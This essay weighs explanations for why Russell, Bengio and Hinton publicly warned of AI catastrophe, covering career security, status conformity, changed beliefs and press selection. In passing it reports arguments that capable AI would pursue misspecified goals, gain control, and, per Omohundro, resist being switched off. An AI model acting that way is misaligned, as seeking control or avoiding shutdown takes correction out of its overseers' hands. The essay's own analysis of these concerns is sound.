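Middle-status conformity explains the early outsiders better than career length does. In the worked calculation of what a person loses by giving a warning, a 25-year-old has a great deal to lose because a long career lies ahead. But that calculation assumes a loss every year, and someone with no post, grant or reputation in machine learning loses almost nothing there each year, however many years remain. The two explanations are compatible, and the sociologists' hypothesis adds a group whose yearly loss is close to zero.

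The view also roughly matches the order of events. Stanford GSB reports that Zuckerman's research suggests change is most likely to come from the bottom of a hierarchy, next most likely from the top, and least likely from the middle. In AI, the outsiders warned first, then Russell, then Bengio and Hinton. The middle didn't lag far behind Bengio and Hinton, though, since thousands of people signed the pause letter within weeks.

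The outsiders fit this view less well because they had their own communities of readers, donors and research institutes, where the accepted view was that AI was dangerous. Phillips and Zuckerman's conditions require an alternative audience like this, so its existence doesn't refute them. But it means the outsiders were hardly dissenting. Hollander pointed out that a person has separate credit in each group, and a member of one of these communities would have used up credit by announcing that AI was safe. The outsiders' warnings are therefore only weak evidence that low status makes people brave.

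Some of the outsiders had low status only within machine learning. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Stephen Hawking, who signed Russell's article, was among the most famous scientists alive.

The hypothesis is also hard to apply to the top of the hierarchy, because it concerns acts that make a person look like an outsider. Talk of AI catastrophe was such an act in 2014, when Russell was eminent but not at the very top of his field. Bengio and Hinton were at the top in 2023, but by then many of their colleagues thought there was a real chance of extinction, so the warning did less to make anyone look like an outsider.

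The two men may also just be inclined to disagree. Both worked on neural networks for years while most AI researchers took little interest, and they became eminent because that choice turned out well. Duguid and Goncalo raise a similar doubt about early studies of conformity, some of which could not rule out that conformist people seek out middling positions. If temperament explains both who dissents and who ends up in the middle, rank does not cause the dissent.

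The predictions of middle-status conformity and the argument from job security differ most clearly for a tenured professor of middling reputation. If job security is what matters, she will say what she thinks, because tenure protects her salary. Middle-status conformity predicts that she will keep quiet, because her colleagues' opinion of her can still rise or fall. Many AI professors had tenure in 2014 and very few of them said what Russell said, which supports middle-status conformity unless most of them were silent because they thought he was wrong.

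## The view that evidence and conscience changed their minds

Russell, Bengio and Hinton give a simpler explanation for their warnings than the economists and sociologists do. Each says that his beliefs about AI changed and that he thought he ought to tell people. If they are right, the tenured professors who said nothing in 2014 may have had no concerns to hold back.

### What convinced Russell

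In the 1980s, soon after moving to Berkeley, Russell read David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young man asks a panel of literary theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them. The question dismays the panelists, who care more about combat than about truth. The scene made Russell realize that somebody could ask the leaders of AI a similar question: what if you succeed?

Russell and Norvig called the last section of their 1995 textbook "What If We Do Succeed?" The section mentioned good and bad outcomes and came to no firm conclusion. Russell had known the question for more than twenty years before the answer alarmed him, and by 2013 he thought it was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

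In telling this story, Russell names no event or machine that changed his mind. A report by Chace, a writer on AI who heard him speak in Cambridge in May 2015, offers a clue. Russell said progress was speeding up in ways that gave even experienced researchers "holy cow!" moments. His examples included IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, self-driving cars, a robot that folded towels, and DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari games at a superhuman level within days. But DeepMind published its Atari results only in December 2013, four months after Russell's conference panel in Beijing, so they can't be what first worried him.

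He also told the Cambridge audience that human-level AI was not imminent, and he refused to give a date. He said that ignoring safety because the danger is distant is like driving towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol first.

Russell's alarm seems to have rested on an argument more than on any particular system. He sets it out in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*):

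1. Researchers build machines to achieve objectives that people give them.
2. People cannot state completely and correctly everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out.
3. The more capable the machine, the more thoroughly it pursues the objective, including at the expense of whatever its designers forgot to mention.
4. A capable enough machine will also act in advance to make sure it achieves the objective, and people may lose control of it.

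None of this requires the machine to be malicious or conscious. Russell compares the problem to stories about genies, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two.

The argument does not depend on when such machines arrive. In the same essay, from the spring of 2022, Russell wrote that general-purpose AI was not close. He thought it was too optimistic to expect more data and computing power to be enough, and he expected the field to rely less on deep learning over the next decade. Those forecasts were soon outdated, but he had already been warning people for nine years while holding roughly that view.

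Chance also affected when the public heard him. In April 2014 National Public Radio called Russell at a conference in Iceland to ask for an interview about *Transcendence*, which he had not yet seen. He had been convinced for at least eight months by then, and the film's release gave him and the three physicists a reason to write for newspaper readers.

The magazine profile *AI and Uncertainty* tells a better-known story about Russell's research. One winter evening in 2014, he was on the Paris Metro, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the way to a choir rehearsal, when it struck him that the purpose of AI was the overall quality of human experience. He concluded that machines should always be uncertain about what people want, so that they keep learning it from people. He already thought the danger was real by then, so the story explains what he decided to do about it rather than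 why he warned of it.

### What convinced Bengio

Bengio encountered Russell's argument four years before he acted on it. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading Russell's *Human Compatible* in draft. He understood the argument intellectually but "had not fully digested" what it meant for him and his career. He endorsed the book, and the paperback quotes him calling it essential reading for anyone who cares about our future. Then he went back to his own research, which aimed to give deep learning the ability to reason deliberately.

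He had reasons for carrying on, which he says are still common in the field. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to enjoy large benefits long before any danger arrived. He also thought nobody could yet design safety measures for AI that far off, because it would probably work quite differently from existing systems. None of these reasons holds if human-level AI is near.

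When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, its command of language struck him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4, released in March, was visibly better at reasoning, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and the training.

This affected Bengio more than it might have affected a researcher in another branch of AI. He had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning would need new ingredients, and he had spent over two years on a method that might supply them. If size alone had brought machines this far and his method could provide some of what was missing, little time might remain before human-level AI. He revised his estimate of when it would arrive to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

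By his account, he then signed the pause letter, worried largely about what people might do with such systems. Afterwards he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. His public statements match this account, since they dealt mostly with misuse in the spring and gave more weight to loss of control by the summer. If he had been hiding a settled belief, he would more likely have revealed all of it at once.

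### What convinced Hinton

Hinton changed his mind about brains as well as machines. He told the *Spectator* in May 2023 that for 49 of the 50 years he worked on neural networks, he assumed brains were better and his programs were "wimpy attempts" to imitate them (Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*). He had expected the work to produce results perhaps a century later, after his death. In the 1980s he saw *The Terminator*, in which a neural network sets out to destroy humanity, and was pleased that somebody had portrayed the technology as promising.

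Hinton changed his view partly because of how language models handled jokes. He was shocked that Google's model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He also tested ChatGPT with a line he had written to a television producer, "Fox News is an oxy moron". *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that ChatGPT at first missed part of the joke. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it explained that he was comparing the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin.

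He explained that a program could do this because digital systems have a better way of learning. A brain runs on only about 30 watts and has about 100 trillion connections, far more than the chatbots had, but people can pass on what they know only slowly, mainly by talking. Identical copies of a digital network can each train on different material and then share the changes to their connections directly, so every copy gains what the others learned.

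Bengio also found this argument persuasive. He puts the capacity of speech at 39 bits a second. A network with 100 billion connection strengths, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 trillion bits. Sending them would take about 1,300 years at the speed of speech, but 16 seconds over a link that carries 100 billion bits a second. Hinton illustrated the argument with a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and so knows even rare diseases well.

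This argument is about how capable machines could become, and doesn't by itself show that they would cause a catastrophe. Hinton's argument for that resembles Russell's. He argued that people will let AI systems set intermediate goals because that makes the systems more useful, and that gaining more control helps with almost any goal. He compared this to a baby who keeps dropping a spoon to make its mother pick it up.

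Hinton was much less careful about the odds. When Lazarus pressed him for the chance that AI would wipe out billions of people, he said that somebody who faces two alternatives and understands very little should say 50 per cent. He admitted that this was sloppy, and it is, because dividing the future into three possibilities would give 33 per cent instead. *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2026) gives his estimate as 10 to 20 per cent, conditional on superintelligence. His views on how machines learn deserve more weight than either figure, because he had studied that subject for half a century.

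According to Bengio's Senate testimony, LeCun had also come to expect human-level AI sooner, but he was not alarmed. *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026) reports his view that researchers understand their models well enough to avoid large, dark surprises. So the new systems could persuade an expert that powerful AI was near, but to conclude that it was dangerous, he also had to accept some version of the argument about control.

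### Responsibility, regret and grandchildren

Bengio's essay describes what led him to voice his fears in public. He recalls a disagreement in 1939 between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10 per cent and thought the cautious course was to play it down. Szilard thought it more cautious to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Bengio agrees with both in a way. He thinks scientists shouldn't claim what they can't support, but people who must make decisions should act before they are sure. He could therefore warn about catastrophe while insisting that he might be wrong.

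Bengio also writes that he often thinks of his grandchild, then 20 months old. This may explain why the new estimate upset him so much, since a disaster 5 to 20 years away, unlike one centuries away, could happen to his grandson before he had finished growing up. But becoming a grandfather doesn't explain why Bengio spoke in March 2023, because the child was born around the end of 2021, about a year before ChatGPT.

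The press preferred to cite regret as the researchers' motive, but the evidence for it is poor. The BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never made that statement. He had said only that the situation was emotionally hard for people who had built a career and an identity on doing something useful.

Hinton contradicted himself about regret within a week. In the *New York Times* interview, which Newser summarized, he said he regretted his work and consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He told Lazarus that he didn't really have regrets, and gave the same excuse as his reason. At a conference that Wednesday, he again said he didn't really have regrets, because nobody could have foreseen this stage of AI.

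Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, reports that by late 2025 Hinton distinguished guilty regret, for doing what one knew at the time was wrong, from regret in hindsight. He denies feeling guilty regret. He also thinks that AI would have arrived only a week or two later without him, which would leave him little to atone for.

Hinton's earlier conduct is better evidence of a conscience than his statements of regret. In 1987, when he was about 39 and far from famous, he left an associate professorship at Carnegie Mellon University and moved to Canada. Bengio told the *Financial Times* that one reason was that the US military funded much of Hinton's research. In 2018 Hinton objected to Google's work for the US military, but he raised it privately with Google co-founder Sergey Brin and didn't sign the public letter that more than 4,000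 colleagues signed. The newspaper's profile, available in The Irish Times as *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out*, presents both episodes as typical of him.

Hinton acted on principle long before he was rich or secure, even to his own disadvantage, but he did so quietly. In 2023 he did so publicly, and his departure from Google might explain that change.

### Hinton's reasons for leaving Google

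Hinton has given several explanations for leaving Google, and they don't quite agree. He first said, in a tweet on 1 May 2023, that he wanted to speak without considering the effect on Google. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he couldn't do that "as long as I'm paid by Google", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*. He said on CNN that it is easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first, as reported in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, an interview with one of his critics.

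Hinton gave Lazarus the fullest of his early explanations for leaving Google, and called his reasons "complicated". He was 75 and found it harder to remember the fine details that technical work requires. He wanted to praise Google's past caution, and thought people would believe him more readily if he no longer worked there. He also thought that people who work for an organization inevitably censor themselves, even when it gives them no instructions about what to say.

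In 2025 Hinton told the *Financial Times* that he had not left Google to speak freely. Ma reports that he said he was 75, could no longer program as well as he used to, and had a lot of Netflix to catch up on. He then thought, "since I am leaving anyway, I could talk about the risks." That December he told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75. He hadn't left "just" to speak freely, but he had timed his departure so that he could talk to the *New York Times* on 1 May 2023.

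Hinton said in the statements that made headlines in 2023 that he left his job so he could speak about AI risk. In 2025 he said he was leaving anyway, and that speaking about it was one of the things he could do afterward. He had already given his age as the first reason when he talked to Lazarus in the week he left, so he didn't make up the later account. It's likely that he was due to retire and that his wish to speak helped him decide when.

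If so, his resignation is weaker evidence of strong convictions than many people assumed, because he gave up perhaps some months of salary that he didn't need. The 2025 version also fits better with the view that security makes dissent easier, because in that version his warning was partly a by-product of retirement.

But Hinton never mentions fear for his career in his explanations. He talks about Google's business and about self-censorship. Bengio, who had seen the resignation coming, said that Hinton could have stayed and spoken out but was too loyal. An academic colleague also had to persuade him to speak. This is closer to the sociologists' loyalty norm than to the economists' career concerns, and Hinton's wealth and age (he was 75) would not have weakened that norm.

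His remark to CBS in March, while he was still at Google, shows how restrained he was. He called extinction not inconceivable, then added, "That's all I'll say," in the version quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He began speaking much more freely within six weeks.

### Did they speak when they believed it or when it was safe?

Each man should have spoken soon after his belief changed if belief was the cause, but soon after speaking came to carry little personal risk if security was the cause.

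| | Belief changed | Speaking became cheap | Spoke publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | By 2013 | Years earlier, with tenure | August 2013; in the press, April 2014 |
| Bengio | Winter and spring of 2023 | Years earlier, with tenure | March 2023; more fully by that summer |
| Hinton | Early 2023 | On leaving Google, about 1 May 2023 | Briefly in March 2023; fully in May |

Russell and Bengio were still in post and had long been secure, and in both cases the date follows the belief.

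Bengio's case is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. ChatGPT gave him new evidence, but it also made the subject respectable, so speaking out became less risky for him in the same months that he changed his mind. Russell had no such advantage in 2013, so his case best supports the view that belief was the cause, although his own later account is the only evidence of when he came to hold that belief.

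We can't separate the two explanations in Hinton's case. He turned 75 in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, so his planned retirement coincided with the new evidence. He spoke up on CBS in March because of what he believed, and his departure helps explain why he said much more in May.

Belief and security could work together, as a change to the rough calculation of what a researcher loses by giving a warning shows. In that calculation, speaking was worth 50 units to everybody. Suppose instead that it is worth 55 units multiplied by the speaker's estimate of the chance of human-level AI within 20 years. A tenured professor who puts the chance at 10 per cent values a warning at 5.5 units but would lose 21 by giving it, so he keeps quiet. If he raises his estimate to 90 per cent, the warning is worth about 50 units and he speaks, though his job is just as safe as before. A junior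 researcher who reaches the same estimate from the same evidence would lose 154 units, provided the damage to a career lasts, so he still says nothing.

In this example, a change of belief determines when people speak out, and security determines which of them do. The dates in the table support the claim about timing. They can't test the claim about security, because all three men were secure and the table includes nobody who held the same belief and stayed silent.

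The security explanation would be much stronger if one of the three had privately held the belief for years and waited. Bengio in 2019 comes closest, since he had read the argument and understood it. But he was tenured and had just won the Turing Award, and he publicly recommended the book that made the argument, which he would be unlikely to do if he were hiding his opinion. In his essay, he attributes the delay to "somehow looking the other way".

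### Whether a career can suppress a belief

That phrase complicates the contrast between sincere belief and career interest. The timing test works only if researchers first form an opinion and then decide whether to voice it. But a career may also influence which opinions they form. Someone who has spent decades on a line of research has a strong reason not to think hard about whether it might kill people, and can avoid the question without lying. So a sincere change of mind could still have a career cause, if it came after that reason had weakened.

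Bengio argues that he and his colleagues, like most people, want to think of themselves as good and their work as worthwhile, so they dismiss painful possibilities or look for reassuring arguments. He admits that on some days he would still like to dismiss those possibilities.

If this is how it works, anonymous surveys are less useful than they seemed. They can reveal worries that researchers hide, but not whether researchers have avoided becoming worried in the first place. A survey might find that junior researchers are as calm in private as in public, but they could still be calm because of their careers.

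It is harder to say whom this kind of pressure affects most. A doctoral student who came to think her field was dangerous might have to abandon her thesis and planned career, whereas Hinton, at 75, was giving up research anyway. That would make people near retirement the freest to believe their field is dangerous. But Bengio mainly describes attachment to work already done, and an eminent researcher has far more past work than a student. Tenure protects his salary but not his belief that his life's work was good. On this reasoning, Hinton and Bengio should have been among the last to see the danger, and something must have overcome their resistance.

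Defenders of Hinton and Bengio can point out that both men reversed their views within months of the same new systems appearing. Hinton was about to retire from a company, while Bengio was a tenured professor planning many more years of research. It would be a strange coincidence if such different careers had freed both men to change their minds in the same winter. More likely, both had seen the same programs do what they had thought impossible for decades. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton described a sudden switch in his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and Bengio also describes changing his mind over a few months.

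Hinton and Bengio are old friends and collaborators, which weakens the reply because they don't count as two independent witnesses. Bengio also credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023 with clearly explaining why digital minds would surpass human ones, though Bengio had signed the pause letter two months earlier.

The other weakness is that the coincidence explains when both men changed their minds, but not why they took so long. Career pressure might have made them demand stronger evidence than they otherwise would have, which ChatGPT then provided to both at once. Russell had reached his conclusion without that evidence, and Bengio had read Russell's reasons in 2019.

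Still, the delay can be explained without psychology. In 2019 a reasonable person could accept Russell's argument and also think human-level AI was a century away. Russell himself gave no date, and in 2022 he thought it was not close. Wright, who interviewed Hinton in 1983, doubts that anyone could have seen clearly at the time where neural networks would lead. Bengio says he looked the other way, but he may partly have made an ordinary forecast that turned out to be wrong, and he may judge it more harshly because he now knows the outcome.

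### How far to trust their own accounts

Psychologists have long known that people are poor judges of their own motives. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. They had no access to the real cause, so they sincerely gave a plausible one.

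The three researchers could all be mistaken in the same way about why they changed their minds. Each can say what he read, which programs he tried and what he concluded, and other people can check much of that, but he can't easily tell whether he would have reached the same conclusion if he had been an untenured lecturer of 30. If security made the conclusion easier to bear, he would probably have noticed only that he found the argument convincing.

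People's memories of their own warnings can also change over time. Hinton told Zhao in 2025 that when he left Google, he had wanted to warn about AI taking control, because people already understood the danger of misuse. Yet much of his *New York Times* interview was about misuse and lost jobs. The reporter may have chosen that emphasis, but Hinton may also have come to remember his first warning as more like his later ones.

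Bengio's and Hinton's most believable statements are the unflattering ones. Bengio gained nothing by admitting that he had understood the danger in 2019 and carried on. Hinton made his departure from Google less dramatic by saying that he had been retiring anyway and wanted to watch Netflix, and his admission that he had censored himself there makes his earlier silence look worse. Bengio also warns that cognitive biases he can't identify are probably still affecting his thinking.

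## The view that others spoke first and only the eminent were heard

Explanations based on security, rank or sincere belief all assume that the three senior men were the first to warn about AI, which may be false. If researchers of every rank gave warnings but newspapers and colleagues listened only to the famous, the pattern would be a selection effect, in which seniority determined who was noticed and had no bearing on who spoke.

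Earlier warnings certainly exist. It is harder to show that eminence decided which of them people heard.

### Warnings from 1951 to 2014

The worry is older than computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, suggested in a newspaper, under a pen name, that machines would come to rule people.

Alan Turing, whose work in the 1930s laid the theoretical basis for computers, took up Butler's idea in a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He was speaking among friends, since the programme's regular panellists included Max Newman, the university's professor of mathematics, and the mathematician Peter Hilton, both of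 whom had worked with him during the war.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, made a much fuller case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with a program that learned draughts from its past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that such machines work faster than people can follow, so people may understand what one is doing only when it is too late to stop it.

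He also argued that a machine will pursue exactly the goal it has, which may not be what its owner wants. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that people had therefore better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. This is most of Russell's argument about objectives, and it appeared in *Science* 54 years before Russell's newspaper article. Russell quotes the passage in *Human Compatible*.

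I. J. Good's 1965 paper was hardly a warning. It begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted in Organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), though Good added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. By 1998, when he was 81, he thought "extinction" might be a better word than "survival", but he wrote this in an autobiographical note he didn't publish.

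The next group began writing around 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no degree, co-founded a small non-profit institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. In 2001 he published a long essay on how to make such an AI friendly. In 2002 Nick Bostrom included a badly programmed superintelligence in a list of ways humanity might end. Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor who ran his own company, argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing machine would try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off unless its designers took care to prevent this. The same year Shane Legg finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and ended it by urging people to prepare early, which might avert disaster.

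Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, more than two months after Russell's article, so he preceded Russell only through his earlier papers.

| Year | Who | Age | Position at the time | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing | 38 or 39 | University post at Manchester; Fellow of the Royal Society | Secure |
| 1960 | Wiener | 65 | Professor at MIT | Secure |
| 1965 | Good | 48 | Research posts at Oxford and the Atlas Computer Laboratory; established statistician | Secure in standing, perhaps less so in post |
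| 2001 | Yudkowsky | 21 | Self-taught; worked for his own institute | Outside the profession |
| 2002 | Bostrom | About 29 | Philosopher without a permanent post | Outside the profession, and insecure |
| 2008 | Omohundro | About 49 | Head of his own small company | Outside academic AI, which he had left |
| 2008 | Legg | About 34 | Doctoral student | Insecure |
| 2014 | Bostrom | 41 | Professor of philosophy at Oxford | Outside the profession, but secure |

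Good's posts come from History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

The three secure people all wrote before 1966, when AI was barely a profession. They could seem eccentric to other mathematicians, but AI researchers had no settled opinion for them to contradict, so their security probably made little difference.

By the 2000s AI was an established field whose researchers regarded such talk as alarmist, and the people on the list who spoke then either held insecure positions in it or worked outside it. Most of them had little standing in AI to lose, so they are weak evidence against the argument from security. Legg is the exception, because he was a junior researcher who hoped to make a career in the field. He co-founded DeepMind two years later.

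The list shows that Russell, Bengio and Hinton were not the first to warn, but it can't show what proportion of all the people who warned were secure, because it has the same bias it is supposed to reveal. People get onto such lists when they are already famous or when their ideas later catch on. If a lecturer in 1975 told her students that intelligent machines might escape human control, historians of AI are unlikely to know about it.

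### How attention follows reputation

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get more recognition for a contribution than unknown scientists get for a similar one. He named the effect after the verse in St Matthew's Gospel in which those who have will receive more, and those who have not will lose even what they have. Most of his evidence came from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. One physicist told her that the world "tends to give the credit to [already] famous people". Merton thought the laureates' testimony credible because they gained from the bias.

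Merton distinguished credit from attention, and attention matters more here. Scientists cannot read everything, so they use an author's name as a guide to what is worth reading. In one study he cites, psychologists chose between 15 and 23 per cent of the articles they read because of who had written them. In another, Nobel laureates had a visibility score of 85 among American physicists, compared with 17 for physicists who had won no awards, though the laureates may also have done better work.

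The effect of a name is easier to isolate when the work stays the same. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once rejected a manuscript that was missing its author's name, taking it for the work of a crank. When the committee learned that the author was the physicist Lord Rayleigh, it found merit in the paper. Merton admitted that almost nobody knew how often this happened.

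Twenty years later, Merton gave a better-documented example in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*. The biologists Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby wrote two papers together and published them back to back. Lewontin, then the better known, was listed first on one and Hubby on the other. Other scientists cited the paper with Lewontin's name first about 525 times and the one with Hubby's first about 310 times. The more cited paper contained the results and the other only the method, which might account for some of the difference. Merton also conceded that his 1968 paper had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that it should have carried her name too.

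A more rigorous test, *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012), found a weaker effect. It measured whether scientists' older papers were cited more often after they became Howard Hughes Medical Investigators, a prestigious appointment in American biomedical research, compared with a matched sample. Citations rose only slightly and briefly. The increase was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain, which suggests that people rely on reputation when they can't easily judge the work itself. Few readers in 2014 or 2023 could judge a prediction that AI might end humanity, so the author's name probably counted for more than it does with an ordinary scientific paper.

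Newspapers are even more selective. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) counted how often major news outlets mentioned the 150 most-cited academic AI experts in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. Ten people received 77 per cent of the mentions in Britain, and ten received 70 per cent in the United States. More than half of the experts in each country received none.

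But these figures also count against the claim that the press listens to whoever is most eminent. Everyone in the sample was a leading researcher, and the study found no statistically significant relation between citations and news mentions. Ties to industry predicted coverage best. Academics with such ties received on average about 35 times as many mentions as those without in Britain, and 21 times as many in America, though these estimates are very uncertain. Technology companies have large press offices, and reporters interviewed for the study said they return to people who reliably give them good quotations. On this evidence, Hinton's job at Google may have helped him get press coverage as much as his Turing Award did.

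Wiener's eminence did not always get him a hearing. In 1949, a year after his book *Cybernetics* appeared, he wrote an essay for the *New York Times* on the coming machine age that, according to Markoff (2013), "never saw the light of day". In a passage Markoff quotes, Wiener predicted "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories adopted the new machines without changing how they valued human beings. By contrast, *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014 although Bostrom was not an AI researcher.

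The Matthew effect worked against Russell that year. He was the only AI researcher who co-wrote the *Transcendence* article, but *The Independent* put Stephen Hawking's name in the headline.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 100 are eminent, and that 2 per cent of each group warn publicly about catastrophe. That makes 2 eminent speakers and 198 others. Now suppose the press covers 90 per cent of the eminent speakers and 0.5 per cent of the rest. On average it will cover 1.8 eminent speakers and about 1 of the others:

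1.8 / (1.8 + 0.99) = 0.65

In this example, eminence has no effect on researchers' willingness to speak. But eminent researchers make up about 65 per cent of the people the public hears from, compared with 1 per cent of those who spoke, so a reader would naturally conclude that eminence makes researchers more willing to speak.

We can learn little about the effect on speaking from the share, because the share barely changes when the eminent become more or less willing to speak. The rows below vary that willingness, while 2 per cent of the other researchers speak and the press behaves as before.

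| Eminent researchers who speak | Eminent share of those covered | Chance that three covered speakers are all eminent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 11% |
| 2% | 65% | 27% |
| 4% | 78% | 48% |

If eminence doubled a researcher's willingness to speak, the chance that all three speakers were eminent would be less than twice as high as if eminence made no difference. Even if eminent researchers were only half as willing as others, all three speakers would be eminent about one time in nine. Three famous names are therefore weak evidence for any explanation based on senior people being freer to speak. The evidence is weaker still because the last column treats the three speakers as independent, while Hinton and Bengio are friends who influenced each other.

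Asking about the "first prominent researchers" makes the problem worse, because it excludes everyone else as if they had received no coverage. Everyone counted is then eminent, whatever the others did. The phrase also rules out people like Yudkowsky, who became prominent because of his warnings and so was not yet prominent when he first gave them.

The pause letter, which had tens of thousands of signatures, closely resembles this example. Fortune (2023), reporting on Hinton's resignation, described the signatories as including some of the top names in technology and mentioned Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

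Someone who expects to be ignored has less reason to speak, which the example has so far left out. In the earlier rough calculation, speaking was worth 50 units to everybody, and a tenured professor in mid-career lost 21 units by doing it. If a warning has value only when the press covers it, an eminent professor can expect to gain 90 per cent of 50, or 45 units, and speaks, while an obscure professor with the same tenure can expect to gain a quarter of a unit and stays silent.

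This view gives another explanation for why many tenured professors said nothing in 2014. Their silence seemed to support middle-status conformity, but they may simply have thought that nobody would listen. If so, eminence does affect who speaks, but because it brings a larger audience rather than because it makes speaking safer.

### Meredith Whittaker's criticism of Hinton

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, gave the best-known version of this view in May 2023. She told Fast Company that the people who had raised the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI were generally women, and particularly women of colour. She said the public had found them easy to ignore, but responded to Hinton with "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

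She had made the same complaint in a tweet quoted by the Daily Dot and had named herself and the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell among the women who "rang the AI alarm years ago". Mitchell said she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, particularly after Gebru's departure in 2020, according to another Fortune (2023) report.

Historians have found a similar pattern in other sciences. In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, Rossiter (1993) collected cases of women scientists whose colleagues had ignored them or denied them credit. She found so many that she proposed calling the pattern the Matilda effect, after the American suffragist Matilda J. Gage. She considered it the counterpart of the second half of Matthew's verse, about those who have little and lose it.

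The evidence on whether news coverage of AI neglects the most-cited women is mixed. Only 18 of the 300 experts in the Reuters Institute study were women. The eight in the United States received 11 per cent of the American mentions, more than their share of the sample, and in the study's statistical model being a woman there was associated with about four times as many mentions. The ten in Britain received 1.4 per cent of the British mentions. But a count of mentions doesn't show whether reporters took the women's worries seriously, and researchers early in their careers, as Whittaker says Gebru and Mitchell were, would be unlikely to be among the 150 most cited.

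A more serious difficulty is that the earlier warnings were mostly about different risks. In *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner*, Olson wrote in 2023 that researchers without "retirement to fall back on" had been giving the same warnings years before Hinton. But she describes Gebru and Mitchell's paper as being about racial and gender bias, the environmental impact of language models, and how hard the models are to understand. None of these is a warning that AI might cause human extinction. Whittaker herself dismisses that idea as something close to a ghost story, and points out that people can still unplug the servers. Yudkowsky and Omohundro have the best claim to have warned of catastrophe before Hinton and been ignored.

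Hinton gave a version of this reply on CNN, where he said Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker answered that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them, and that Hinton, who had millions, was not one of them. They disagreed about which harms matter more. Someone could side with Whittaker and still accept that she and Hinton were warning about different things.

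The reply works less well for what Bengio and Hinton first said in 2023, much of which concerned disinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Critics like Whittaker had been talking about corporate control of AI for years, and the press did treat it as news when two famous men raised it.

In criticizing Hinton, Whittaker also argued that people can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and that senior colleagues who say nothing when a company punishes its critics tacitly endorse the punishment. If she is right, eminent people's silence helps keep junior people quiet, and the shortage of junior voices is partly real, not only an impression that the press creates.

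### What selection leaves unexplained

In the worked example, 98 of the 100 eminent researchers say nothing, which is an unexplained assumption. LeCun was as eminent as Bengio and Hinton and had a senior post at a technology company, so a warning from him would have made headlines too. He dismisses the danger instead, and the press reports that as well. The press's bias towards famous people can't explain why they disagree.

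At first sight, this view explains the timing of the warnings better. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, examined 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, coverage of AI rose tenfold, focused more on experts and political leaders, and associated AI more closely with danger. Anyone who warned about AI in the spring of 2023 therefore had a much larger audience than they would have had a year earlier.

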